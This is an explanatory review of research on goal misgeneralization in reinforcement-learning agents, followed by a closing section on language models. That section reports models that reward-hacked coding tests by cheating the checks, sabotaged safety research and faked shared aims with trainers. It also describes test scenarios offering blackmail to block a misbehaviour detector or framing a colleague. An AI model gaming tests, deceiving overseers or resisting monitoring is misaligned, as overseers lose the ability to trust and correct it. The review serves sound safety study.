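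*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations that such agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. The researchers trained neural networks to play arcade-style games from the picture on the screen. A program generated about 100,000 levels for each game, so the agents could not rely on memorised moves and had to learn to jump, dodge and find their way.

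In an unfamiliar kind of level, an agent may lose these skills and get stuck or wander about. Langosco and colleagues studied agents that kept their skills but used them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Such an agent has learned a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Competently pursuing a proxy goal in situations unlike training is called *goal misgeneralization*.

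### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of an obstacle course. It gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

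A maze game gave a similar result. The agent, a mouse, was rewarded for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Other agents trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around the corner. The larger the region, the better they did on mazes with the cheese in a random place, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

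In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that looked for keys did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The keys probably became valuable to the agent in the same way that the door became valuable to the mouse after the mouse learned that the door led to cheese.

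The agents had two parts, a *critic* that estimates the value of each state, V(s), and an *actor* that chooses the moves and learns from the critic. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to scenes at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, so a single reward function had produced two different proxies inside one agent. The value estimates were therefore a poor guide to what the agent would do.

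Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The reward was still 10 points for a coin, so someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted the same behaviour from both groups of agents and been wrong about one.

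The coin experiment is still a standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralization.

### Colour, shape and chance

In a second maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 test mazes, leaving out cases where the way to the gem led through the line. It seemed to respond to colour more than shape.

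Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze to find out why. They noticed that the original game shrank the picture before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the comparison had favoured the gem. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

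This seems to result from how the agents receive colours. Each picture enters the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red component or its green one, and both methods work perfectly in training. An agent that happens to learn the green method will later go for a green line and may largely ignore a red one. A preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

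The agents in each comparison differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the network's initial connections and the levels it trains on. With plain black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line as a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour channel explains much, but not all, of the original result.

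In rare cases, the random seed also produced an agent with unusual preferences. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A twin study would count such differences between identical twins as non-shared environment.

### Short games, bad partners and vanishing trees

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that other training conditions matter too. In the paper's Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points themselves but destroy any monster that runs into the agent. Some agents trained on 25-step games and others on games of 100 or 200 steps. All then played 200-step games.

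During the first 25 steps, there are almost always monsters, so shields are useful. Later in the game, the agents have often destroyed all the monsters, and only apples matter. Agents trained on short games kept collecting shields even then, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on long games. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. The rules and the reward were the same for all the agents, but the short games ended before agents could learn what to do without monsters.

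The short-game agents still ate apples, so they had not learned to want shields above everything. Their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the most extreme proxy.

Another experiment tested whether an agent would abandon a proxy when its reward fell. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had trained with a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. An agent whose goal was reward should have stopped following. This fits Turner's argument that training on reward need not produce an agent whose goal is reward. However, the agent had also trained to predict where its partner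 was, so reward was not the only influence on its behaviour.

These agents had stopped learning by the time of the test, but the agent in Tree Gridworld never stops learning. It gets a point for each tree it cuts down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent is too unskilled to cut down many trees, so cutting more always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when only a few remain.

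The continuous-learning account would predict roughly this. The agent's success created a situation in which cutting as fast as possible earned a different amount from cutting sustainably, and its goal then changed. But the correction depended on trees growing back. In versions where they could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down the last tree and never recovered.

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment, but they varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, whereas Langosco and colleagues had varied how often it moved. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the whole level.

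Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization. The experiments therefore show that it can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Why reward does not correct a proxy

Reward can change an agent's goal only if it is higher for one kind of behaviour than for another. When the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent seeking the coin and an agent running right make the same moves and collect the same 10 points. Each success strengthens both tendencies, so training on another million levels of the same kind would not favour one over the other.

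A *distinguishing level* could separate the two goals. This is a training situation in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, for example, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

More accurate reward doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers want it to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer they would judge to be true. If their judgements are always correct during training, both policies receive full reward. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is right.

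When the reward fits more than one goal, Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are simple to detect or that come up more often than the intended goal, as keys come up more often than opened chests. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why agents might favour simple goals. A simple goal needs fewer of the network's connections to have particular values, so more of the possible networks will pursue it, and training is more likely to end at one of them. The post included no experiments to support this conjecture, and a commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more. Simplicity also can't explain why one agent used the red channel and another the green.

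### When distinguishing levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that partly answers how many distinguishing levels are needed to correct a proxy.

Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the reward so that an agent's total for any level lies between 0 and 1. Training in practice never finds perfect behaviour, so suppose it may end with any behaviour whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α is no larger than ε, some behaviour that fully pursues the proxy goal is within that tolerance.

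Suppose that 2 per cent of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 5 per cent. In the other 98 per cent, pursuing the proxy earns as much as anything could. In the distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole reward. The average loss is therefore at most

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

This is less than 0.05, so the agent counts as near-optimal although it has the wrong goal. After training, if 90 per cent of the levels it meets are distinguishing and it loses more than half the reward in each, its average loss will be more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

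Whether a proxy survives depends on how much it costs as well as on how rarely the cost arises. With the same tolerance of 0.05:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Reward lost in each | Average loss in training | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 | No |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 | Yes |

The theorem covers only what is possible, not any tendency the learner has to prefer one goal over another. In CoinRun, changing 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to prevent most of the failure. Either training was accurate to within less than 2 per cent, or the agents learned to seek the coin even though a proxy would also have been good enough.

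#### The share needed in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games in which they varied the share of levels that distinguished the rewarded goal from a proxy goal, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels.

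When training levels were drawn at random, agents learned the intended goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests only once distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough. Below these shares, the agents still navigated well and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had not simply failed to learn. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun would have been too low for the corner game and Keys and Chests.

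Follow-up experiments on the dish game suggest that the threshold depends partly on how long agents train. When 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, agents pursued the dish after the usual 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. When distinguishing levels were rarer still, even 1.5 billion steps reduced pursuit of the dish only a little.

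The format of the agent's input also mattered. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, to make the dish more prominent. With only one grid for the dish, agents were fairly resistant to the proxy even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish, even with the same reward and mix of levels.

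### Choosing levels by regret

Trainers could add more distinguishing levels if they knew what the proxy was, but they often won't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed finding such levels through the agent's *regret*, which is the most reward any agent could get in a level minus the reward this agent gets. An agent that runs to the corner has little regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that picks levels with high regret will therefore tend to pick the ones where the proxy fails, without needing a description of the proxy.

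Ordinary training maximises *expected value*, the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative, *minimax regret*, minimises the agent's regret on whatever mix of levels is worst for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization. An agent that can see the whole level could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on any other mix, including the one it meets after training.

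The agent that loses 0.4 in each distinguishing level passed when such levels made up a tenth of training, because its average loss was 0.04. Its worst-case regret is at least 0.4 however rare the levels are, so it now fails with a tolerance of 0.05.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method on the corner game, selecting the levels where the agent scored lowest. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the collected levels were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent can learn nothing from these impossible mazes. Selection by regret leaves them out because no other agent could do better there, so the agent's regret is zero.

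#### Results and failures

One practical method keeps a collection of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A second method also makes small changes to these levels, such as moving a wall, to produce more like them. In the corner game, every version of these methods taught agents to seek the cheese when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas random selection needed about 10 per cent. The strongest version combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked well in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the underlying levels was distinguishing.

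That exact calculation needs a special program for each game. A more general method estimates the best possible score in a level as the agent's highest score there so far. In Keys and Chests, the editing method did worse with this estimate than choosing levels at random. Where there are many keys and only three chests, an agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high score by luck. Its highest score is therefore low, which makes its estimated regret low, so the program skips the levels the agent most needs to train on.

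Selection also takes longer to find distinguishing levels when they are rarer, and if there are none, the program has nothing to select. Editing can solve this problem only if the edits can produce distinguishing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese, agents learned to seek it even though it was always in the corner in the original levels.

The guarantee assumes that the program can choose any situation the agent will meet later. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker. Training must also make the worst-case regret small, which the existing methods did not always do.

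### Reward and coverage together

In these experiments, the reward and the range of training situations together determined the agents' goal. Agents rewarded for reaching cheese learned to seek it if training included enough mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner, and otherwise learned to seek the corner. These mazes allowed the same reward function to train a choice between the cheese and the corner, which the agents had never had to make before.

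When the training levels didn't determine which goal an agent learned, its design and chance did, as with the copies of the dish and the random seeds. Earlier tasks may also matter for agents that learn several in turn, which is the subject of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The two children with the same likings are in a similar position. In the fishing port, a love of boats never conflicts with a love of approval, so nothing corrects a child who acquires one instead of the other.

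### Whether the agents have goals

A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of pressing the button for "right". The researchers' definitions allow for this. Shah and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and they state explicitly that the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it.

Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is seeking a goal, or it is a *device* that responds in a fixed way to what is in front of it. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first explanation makes its path more probable. They tried the test on artificial paths in a small grid. A path that led to the goal's old position from any starting point had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until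 it met a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger games, so the test does not show what the CoinRun agents were doing.

The objection is strongest for CoinRun, where an agent can run right without knowing about any destination. It is weaker for the mazes, because no single habit of movement would get an agent to the corner of an unfamiliar maze. The agent has to take different turns each time and sometimes move away from the corner to get round a wall.

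Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, searched inside one of the maze agents for anything that functioned as a goal. During training, its cheese had always been in a small region at the top right. Of 128 groups of artificial neurons about halfway through the network, they found 11 whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

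Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting one of the network's 32,768 activity values at that stage to a high number. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not always work, and it was harder to steer the agent to places far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

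The network contains a signal for where the cheese is, and changing that signal changes where the agent goes. This is good evidence that pursuing cheese is part of how the agent works and not only an observer's description of its behaviour. But the agent seems to have two competing aims rather than a single goal. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese in 71 per cent. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the junction, predicted its choice correctly 82 per cent of the time. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even at the same walking distance. The two aims look like a simple case of the shards that Turner, one of the co-authors, had proposed for people.

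Two agents with the same reward function can go to different places in the same maze with the cheese in the middle, whether or not they want anything in the sense a person does. None of these experiments provides evidence about whether they do.

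## Predicting a maze agent's preferences from its training history

Many learners pass through several tasks in turn, each with its own reward. A child might learn to love boats in a fishing port, then move inland at ten and join a choir. A learner's *training history* is the full sequence of tasks, rewards and data it has encountered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well this history predicts which objects an agent will seek in new mazes.

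Brown and Young's agents trained in random eight-by-eight mazes and earned reward for reaching an object, which was a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one object throughout. Others trained on one object and then continued training the same network on a second. The first analysis covered 108 agents and the second covered 298, which included agents that had trained with an unrewarded object also in the maze.

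After training, each agent faced mazes containing two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first or reached neither.

### Coherent preferences

The agents' choices could have depended on odd details of each pair, in which case it would make little sense to speak of preferences. To check, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score for each agent, the kind of rating that chess players have. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one object over the other:

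P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A lead of 400 points, for example, means the agent should choose A about 91 per cent of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were correct for about 90 per cent of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. One number per object summarises most of an agent's choices, even with colours and shapes it never saw in training.

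Most objects scored lower than reaching neither object, though agents trained on a wider variety of colours and shapes pursued more objects.

### Old values and new ones

Shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least effect of any colour, probably because the maze walls were black too.

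In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. The reward favoured neither colour nor shape in either study, so the difference must have come from the pictures, the networks and chance. Brown and Young attribute their result to their type of network, which earlier researchers had found to sort images more by shape than by colour.

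Values from the first stage often persisted. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. To check whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed in only one feature of the first object. Agents that had started with a blue object, for example, valued blue much more at the end than agents that had started with another colour. The second stage didn't penalize these older preferences, because an agent loses no reward by also liking blue diamonds when the maze contains only a red cross.

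Old values could also block new ones. When an agent had first trained on a red object of another shape, training on a red cross strengthened its preference for red, and it ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Agents' reward usually dropped when the object changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents had no drop because they were already seeking a feature of the new object. Such agents have little left to learn, which may be why old values block new ones.

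Brown and Young's agents generally recovered after the switch. They could still learn the new task while keeping their old preferences. Persistence therefore seems different from *primacy bias*, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one of that paper's experiments, too much training on the first interactions ruined all the learning that followed. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since moved from overfitting to more measurable causes, such as artificial neurons that stop responding. These causes may still contribute to persistence and blocking.

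### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training on a much smaller scale. The real network has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, while the simulation has ten, as many as there are colours and shapes. At each stage, the simulation adjusts these numbers in whatever direction would earn more reward.

An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features, so a red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of cross. When the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent goes for it with probability

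e^v ÷ (1 + e^v)

Training raises v, but the simulation also includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, so given enough steps v settles at a target T. When Brown and Young fitted the method to their agents, T was about 1.4, at which the simulated agent goes for a lone object about 81 per cent of the time.

They then derived a formula for the result of a whole stage of training:

w_new = w_old + [(T − v) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

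Here w is the list of ten numbers, and φ describes the rewarded object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. S is a table of *saliences*, which sets how strongly each feature affects learning, and v is the object's value before the stage begins (φ · Sw). Many settings of w would give the object a value of T. The formula moves w to the nearest one, an operation called a *projection*, so training changes the agent's values only as much as needed to bring the object's value to T.

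If all features have equal weight, the formula divides the shortfall, T − v, equally among the features of the rewarded object. Suppose all values start at 0 and T is 4. An agent trains on a red cross, which is worth 0, so the shortfall is 4, and red and cross each gain 2.

The agent then trains on a red ring. This is already worth 2, because the agent values red, so the shortfall is only 2, and red and ring each gain 1. Red is now worth 3, cross 2 and ring 1. The red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5, while the red ring is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The agent therefore prefers the red cross, although its last reward was for the red ring. An agent trained only on the red ring has the opposite preference:

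| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The second row shows both of Brown and Young's main findings. Cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. Ring has a value of 1 instead of 2 because red's existing value has already made up half the shortfall.

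The order of the stages matters here only because the two objects share a colour. If the second object were a blue ring, whichever object came second would start at 0, and all four features would end at 2. In the real agents, too, reversing the stages often changed preferences considerably when the objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

#### Unequal features

Real features differ in strength. In the fitted table, cross has a strength of 8.9, ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Ignoring the features' effects on one another, each feature's share of the shortfall is proportional to its strength. Cross would therefore account for about two-thirds of what an agent learns from a red cross, while diamond would account for less than half of what it learns from a red diamond. This matches the direction of the preferences in the two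 agents trained on those objects.

In the table, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which the agents never saw in training. Perhaps the two look alike to the network, since each object occupies only a 16-by-16 patch of the picture.

#### Adding the old object to the new mazes

The agent in the example prefers the red cross because its second stage never made it choose between the cross and the reward. If each second-stage maze had also contained a red cross that earned nothing, it would have been a distinguishing level, because the agent would have missed its reward by going to the cross.

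In Brown and Young's equations for this case, the red cross is worth 4 and the red ring 2 at the start of the second stage, so the agent would choose the cross about 87 per cent of the time. Almost all the learning goes into the features that differ between the two objects: for every 0.88 that the first adjustment adds to the value of ring, it takes 0.87 from cross and adds only 0.02 to red.

So an old value may last longer if the learner stops encountering the thing it values. A young sailor who moves to a town without boats might still love sailing years later. In a town where people sail but praise only singing, sailing would compete with singing for the sailor's time, and the love of sailing would be more likely to fade.

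### Blocking in animals

Brown and Young point out that their formula closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn that a cue predicts an outcome. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, explain the model, which changes the value V of a cue after each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the combined prediction of all the cues present. The rate α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. As in the maze formula, the learner corrects a single shortfall, and the more noticeable cues take more of the correction.

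Sosa and Treviño illustrate blocking with a squirrel that learns to find fruit by the shape of a tree. In another season the tree also gives off an odour. The squirrel already expects fruit when it sees the shape, so it learns little about the odour and ignores it when the shape is out of sight. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* applies the same reasoning to the brain's dopamine signal and describes learning about a reward as shared among all the cues present.

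Blocking in animals is less reliable than it once seemed. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to reproduce it in mice and rats, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Soto replied that established learning theories could explain most of these failures, for example because some cues were naturally more noticeable than others. Both sides accept that how noticeable the cues are probably affects whether blocking occurs. The parallel with maze agents therefore gives some reason to expect blocking in people's values, but not everywhere.

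Treviño and colleagues found better evidence that order matters in animals by giving two groups of mice the same problems in opposite orders. To escape from a water tank, the mice had to choose the arm of a Y-shaped maze marked with a particular cue. One group started with cues that were easy to tell apart and moved on to harder ones, while the other started with the hardest.

The mice that started with easy problems could later solve hard ones on which the other group performed only at chance level. The mice that started with hard problems performed better at their peak and, when the researchers removed the escape platform, searched for it longer. The order of the problems changed what the mice could do and how long they persisted, though all of them presumably still wanted to get out of the water.

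### How much each part of the history adds

Brown and Young compared versions of their method that used different amounts of information. Each version predicted how likely the agent was to reach one object, the other or neither. They scored these predictions by their *loss*, which measures their distance from the agent's actual choices. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0. They also counted how often each version correctly predicted which object the agent preferred, leaving out near-ties.

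| Information used | Loss, all agents | Preferred object named correctly | Loss on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal chances) | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |
| Last reward only | 0.204 | 77% | 0.264 |
| All stages, without their order | 0.153 | 87% | 0.202 |
| Full history | 0.151 | 88% | 0.185 |

Knowing the last reward lowers the loss by 0.164, about 76 per cent of the total improvement. Adding the earlier stage lowers it by another 0.051 (about 23 per cent), and adding the order of the stages lowers it by only 0.002 more (about 1 per cent).

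Order matters more in the last column, where it accounts for about 9 per cent of the improvement. For this test, Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents trained on one object, then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages. The overall figure includes one-stage agents, for which order can't matter, and many agents whose two objects had nothing in common. It could therefore be small even if order had large effects when the objects shared a feature.

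The predictions in the table depend on information about the network as well as the rewards, so they do not show that reward alone determines three-quarters of an agent's preferences. Someone who knew the rewards but not the network would predict less well. Even the version that uses only the last reward relies on 57 fitted numbers, mostly saliences, which Brown and Young estimated from the behaviour of other agents. These numbers describe how this kind of network responds to these pictures. When Brown and Young removed the effects of features on one another, the loss of the full-history version rose from 0.151 to 0.177, about twelve times the rise from ignoring order.

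No version could have reached a loss of 0, because the loss was still 0.092 when Brown and Young gave each agent its own score for every object, fitted directly to its choices. Taking 0.092 as the lowest achievable loss, the full-history version achieved about 79 per cent of the possible improvement over equal chances, and the version using only the last reward achieved 59 per cent.

### When training stops

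An agent's history also includes how long it trained. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents through training in an open room where a mouse seeks cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others.

A typical agent improved in three long stages, with quick changes between them. At first it moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top left, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. If training had ended during the middle stage, the agent would have sought the corner, even though the reward and the mix of episodes would have been the same.

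Elliott and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between reward and simplicity. They analysed an idealised learner that, after n episodes, favours the behaviour with the lowest value of

n × G + λ × log n

G is the behaviour's average regret (the reward it misses), and λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce it. The first term grows much faster than the second, so training can favour a simple but inferior behaviour early on and a more complex, better one later.

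For example, suppose that seeking the corner loses 0.05 more reward per episode than seeking the cheese, but its complexity is 200 lower. The learner will favour the corner until n ÷ log n reaches 200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000, which takes about 43,000 episodes. If seeking the corner lost half as much reward, the switch would take about 91,000 episodes, so a proxy goal can last a long time if it loses little reward.

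In the experiments, estimated complexity rose from an average of 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, as the theory predicts. This supports the suggestion that agents learn proxy goals partly because those goals are simpler. But Elliott and colleagues have not established how closely ordinary training follows their idealised learner, so the formula can't yet be used to predict when a real agent will change its goal.

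Brown and Young likewise note that much longer training might make saliences and earlier values less important. A preference that looks permanent after two stages could disappear with more training.

### What the random seed changes

Two agents with the same task, rewards and length of training can still differ because their random seeds differ. For example, with some settings in the cheese experiments, only agents with certain seeds skipped the corner-seeking stage.

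Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied seeds much more thoroughly in the maze with lines and gems. They trained their roughly 1,000 agents mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in the seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They also counted the agents' steps to separate differences in preference from differences in skill. A trained agent typically needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

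Most agents trained on a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several in the first group had no preference and navigated just as well. Training scores would not have shown this difference in preference, because all these agents reliably reached the yellow line.

The agents' arbitrary choice of colour channel explains many such differences, but not all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background. Such a line appears only in the red channel, so the researchers expected the agents to learn much the same thing. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

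A few agents had stranger preferences. One trained to reach a red line competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green. Another, trained on a white line, readily pursued purple lines but did worse than random movement when each line was pure red, green or blue.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare a network's initial connections to genes and its training mazes to an environment. In their experiments, a single random seed set both, so the results don't show which of the two made the agents differ. Varying one while keeping the other fixed would be equivalent to a twin or adoption study, but much easier to arrange.

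Random seeds also limit what Brown and Young's results can show, because they trained only one agent for each history. Their general findings are fairly safe because they average over many combinations of colours and shapes, but any single agent's preferences could be partly due to chance. Chance may also explain some of the gap between the loss of 0.151 from the full history and the loss of 0.092 from scores fitted to each agent. Training twenty agents on each history would show how much of that gap even the best description of the tasks and rewards could close.

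Brown and Young also trained all their agents on the same maze task, with the same type of network and learning method, in at most two stages. The projection formula may apply more widely, but they have not yet tested it on longer training histories or on agents that learn in other ways. It assumes that the values of features add up, so it could not describe an agent that liked red crosses and blue rings but disliked red rings and blue crosses. The saliences would have to be estimated again for a different network, and perhaps for different pictures.

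## Language models trained on the same reward under different instructions

The maze agents started with random connections, so all their preferences formed while they were receiving reward. A language model learns a great deal before it receives any. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. To do this well, the model has to learn how different kinds of people behave, and how machines behave in fiction. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program or a second model scores them. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model can already write like a patient tutor or a film villain, so the reward only has to strengthen some of these dispositions relative to others.

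Researchers can keep the reward the same and change either the instructions the model is given during training or the text it was trained on beforehand.

### Cheating on coding tests

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by cheating the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make its program quit before the tests run, so that no test can fail. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed such cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

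Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered it earlier in 2025, when a model they trained to write insecure code also began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then told models during training that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

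Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Every model got hints about how to cheat. Some were also told that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. All the models were trained on the same reward, with five training runs per condition.

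Afterwards, Jose and Stastny put the models in new situations. In one, a model learned that its company was about to install a system that could detect misbehaviour, and had information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. A separate model rated conversations from 101 other scenarios on eight kinds of misbehaviour. The overall score, from 0 to 1, was the average of these ten measures.

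Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had permission cheated too, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted no difference between the two groups.

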